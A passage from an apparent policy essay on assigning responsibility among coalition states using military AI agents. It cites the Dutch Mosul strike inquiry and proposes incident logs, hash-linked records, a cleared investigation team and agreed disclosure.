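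The Dutch red card holder saw nothing in the file to suggest civilians were present. The inquiry argues that coalitions depend on trust because no member can verify all the intelligence itself, a problem the Dutch had already faced at Hawija. Under the 2001 articles, the strike was Dutch conduct. Article 16 would probably not apply to the United States, because nothing in the inquiry suggests that it knew families were in the building.

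The relatives had held the Dutch state liable in 2023, according to *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* (2026), a statement by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. In a letter to parliament of 25 March, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), the minister reported apologising to them and offering a "voluntary" payment because of the exceptional circumstances. Calling the payment voluntary lets the state pay without conceding that it legally owes the money. Dutch prosecutors had found no sign of a crime. The inquiry concluded that no one involved was to blame, but this deserves some caution because ministry staff were examining their own ministry. Its finding that the target was wrong is easier to trust because it went against the ministry's interests.

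The Dutch took years to learn of the deaths. In 2017 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reported the suspected deaths to US Central Command, which directed the operation. Central Command judged the report "non credible" and did not tell the Netherlands, which learned of the report from journalists in 2023. Central Command kept that judgement in September 2025, after receiving the Dutch evidence, and had not answered follow-up questions when the inquiry closed. The ally that struck the other building replied only in December 2025. It said its footage was too poor to show the damage and could be shared only through a procedure for legal assistance in criminal cases.

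### What to log

An investigation of the cable incident would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the date of the underlying evidence | Whether B's warning arrived, and how old the evidence was |
| Model version and settings | Whether A was running the agent it had tested |
| Rules in force | Which permissions and caveats applied at that minute |
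| Labels | Who could read each report, and for what purpose |
| Replies | Who consented, refused or stayed silent, and on what conditions |
| The human who decided | In what capacity that person acted, and what he or she had seen |

The log should also contain each agent's exact output, since rerunning the model may not reproduce it. The states also need to keep the model itself, even after its supplier retires it. The Mosul inquiry reached its findings almost ten years after the strike, and few suppliers will support a model for that long. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, lists auditability and incident communication among the matters states should address when they buy military AI. The time of purchase is also when states can most easily demand such records.

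Establishing responsibility is harder when no single state is cleared to read the whole log. C can't see A's report, and A and B have no right to see the advice that C's minister received. Originator control may also prevent A from naming the satellite its report came from.

If each state kept its own log and linked the entries with hashes, the states would not have to pool these secrets. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and it changes if anyone alters the record. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and the states regularly exchange their latest hashes, so nobody can later rewrite an old entry unnoticed. The method could also show that the orchestrator dropped a warning from B. B's log would hold the orchestrator's signed receipt, which includes the warning's hash. If that hash were missing from the list of inputs behind the recommendation, investigators would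 know that the orchestrator had left the warning out, even if B had not yet revealed what it said. As with provenance tokens, short entries such as "refuse" need a random number added before hashing so that partners can't guess them.

Hashes can't show that an entry was true when a state wrote it, and they can't force the state to disclose it. Each state could nominate an investigator in advance to a jointly cleared team, which would read all the logs after a death and publish its findings. This is the best way to trace a fault from A's sensor to C's captain. However, A could block an embarrassing conclusion by calling it secret, and C's investigator might be unable to explain the evidence to C's parliament. The agreement could let A remove its sources and methods from the report but not the finding that its agent failed.

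The third option is agreed disclosure, in which each state promises to release a short list of facts after an incident, such as whether its unit acted, when and where, and the date of the harm estimate. Without such a promise, F might not be able to establish whose conduct it was. Airwars' *Dutch MoD releases results of largest ever assessment of civilian harm allegations* reports that the coalition against ISIS has conceded more than 300 incidents, but only four members have acknowledged harm from their own actions. Airwars campaigns for more openness, but the ministry's review shows that disclosure can help rule out a state's involvement. After the Netherlands published the coordinates of almost 2,200 weapon deployments, Airwars identified 61 allegations near them. The ministry ruled out Dutch involvement in 39 and found too little detail to assess the other 22.

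When one state discloses that it did not carry out a strike, fewer allies remain who could have, which gives them a reason to object to the disclosure. The coalition admitted responsibility for a strike in May 2015 that killed at least six members of one family, but Britain and the Netherlands have each said that they did not carry it out. Disclosure therefore works better when coalition members commit to it together. The Netherlands now wants its partners to tell it directly whenever they receive an allegation about a Dutch strike, and has begun exploratory talks with several of them.

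A coalition would probably need all three methods: hashes for every task, the cleared team for deaths or serious damage, and disclosure for the people harmed. Wider international commitments are too weak to replace a specific agreement. At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles that include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information on national oversight. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the sharing applies only "where consistent with national security". A could use that exception to withhold every record F needs, so A, B and C should agree on the terms of disclosure before they connect their agents.
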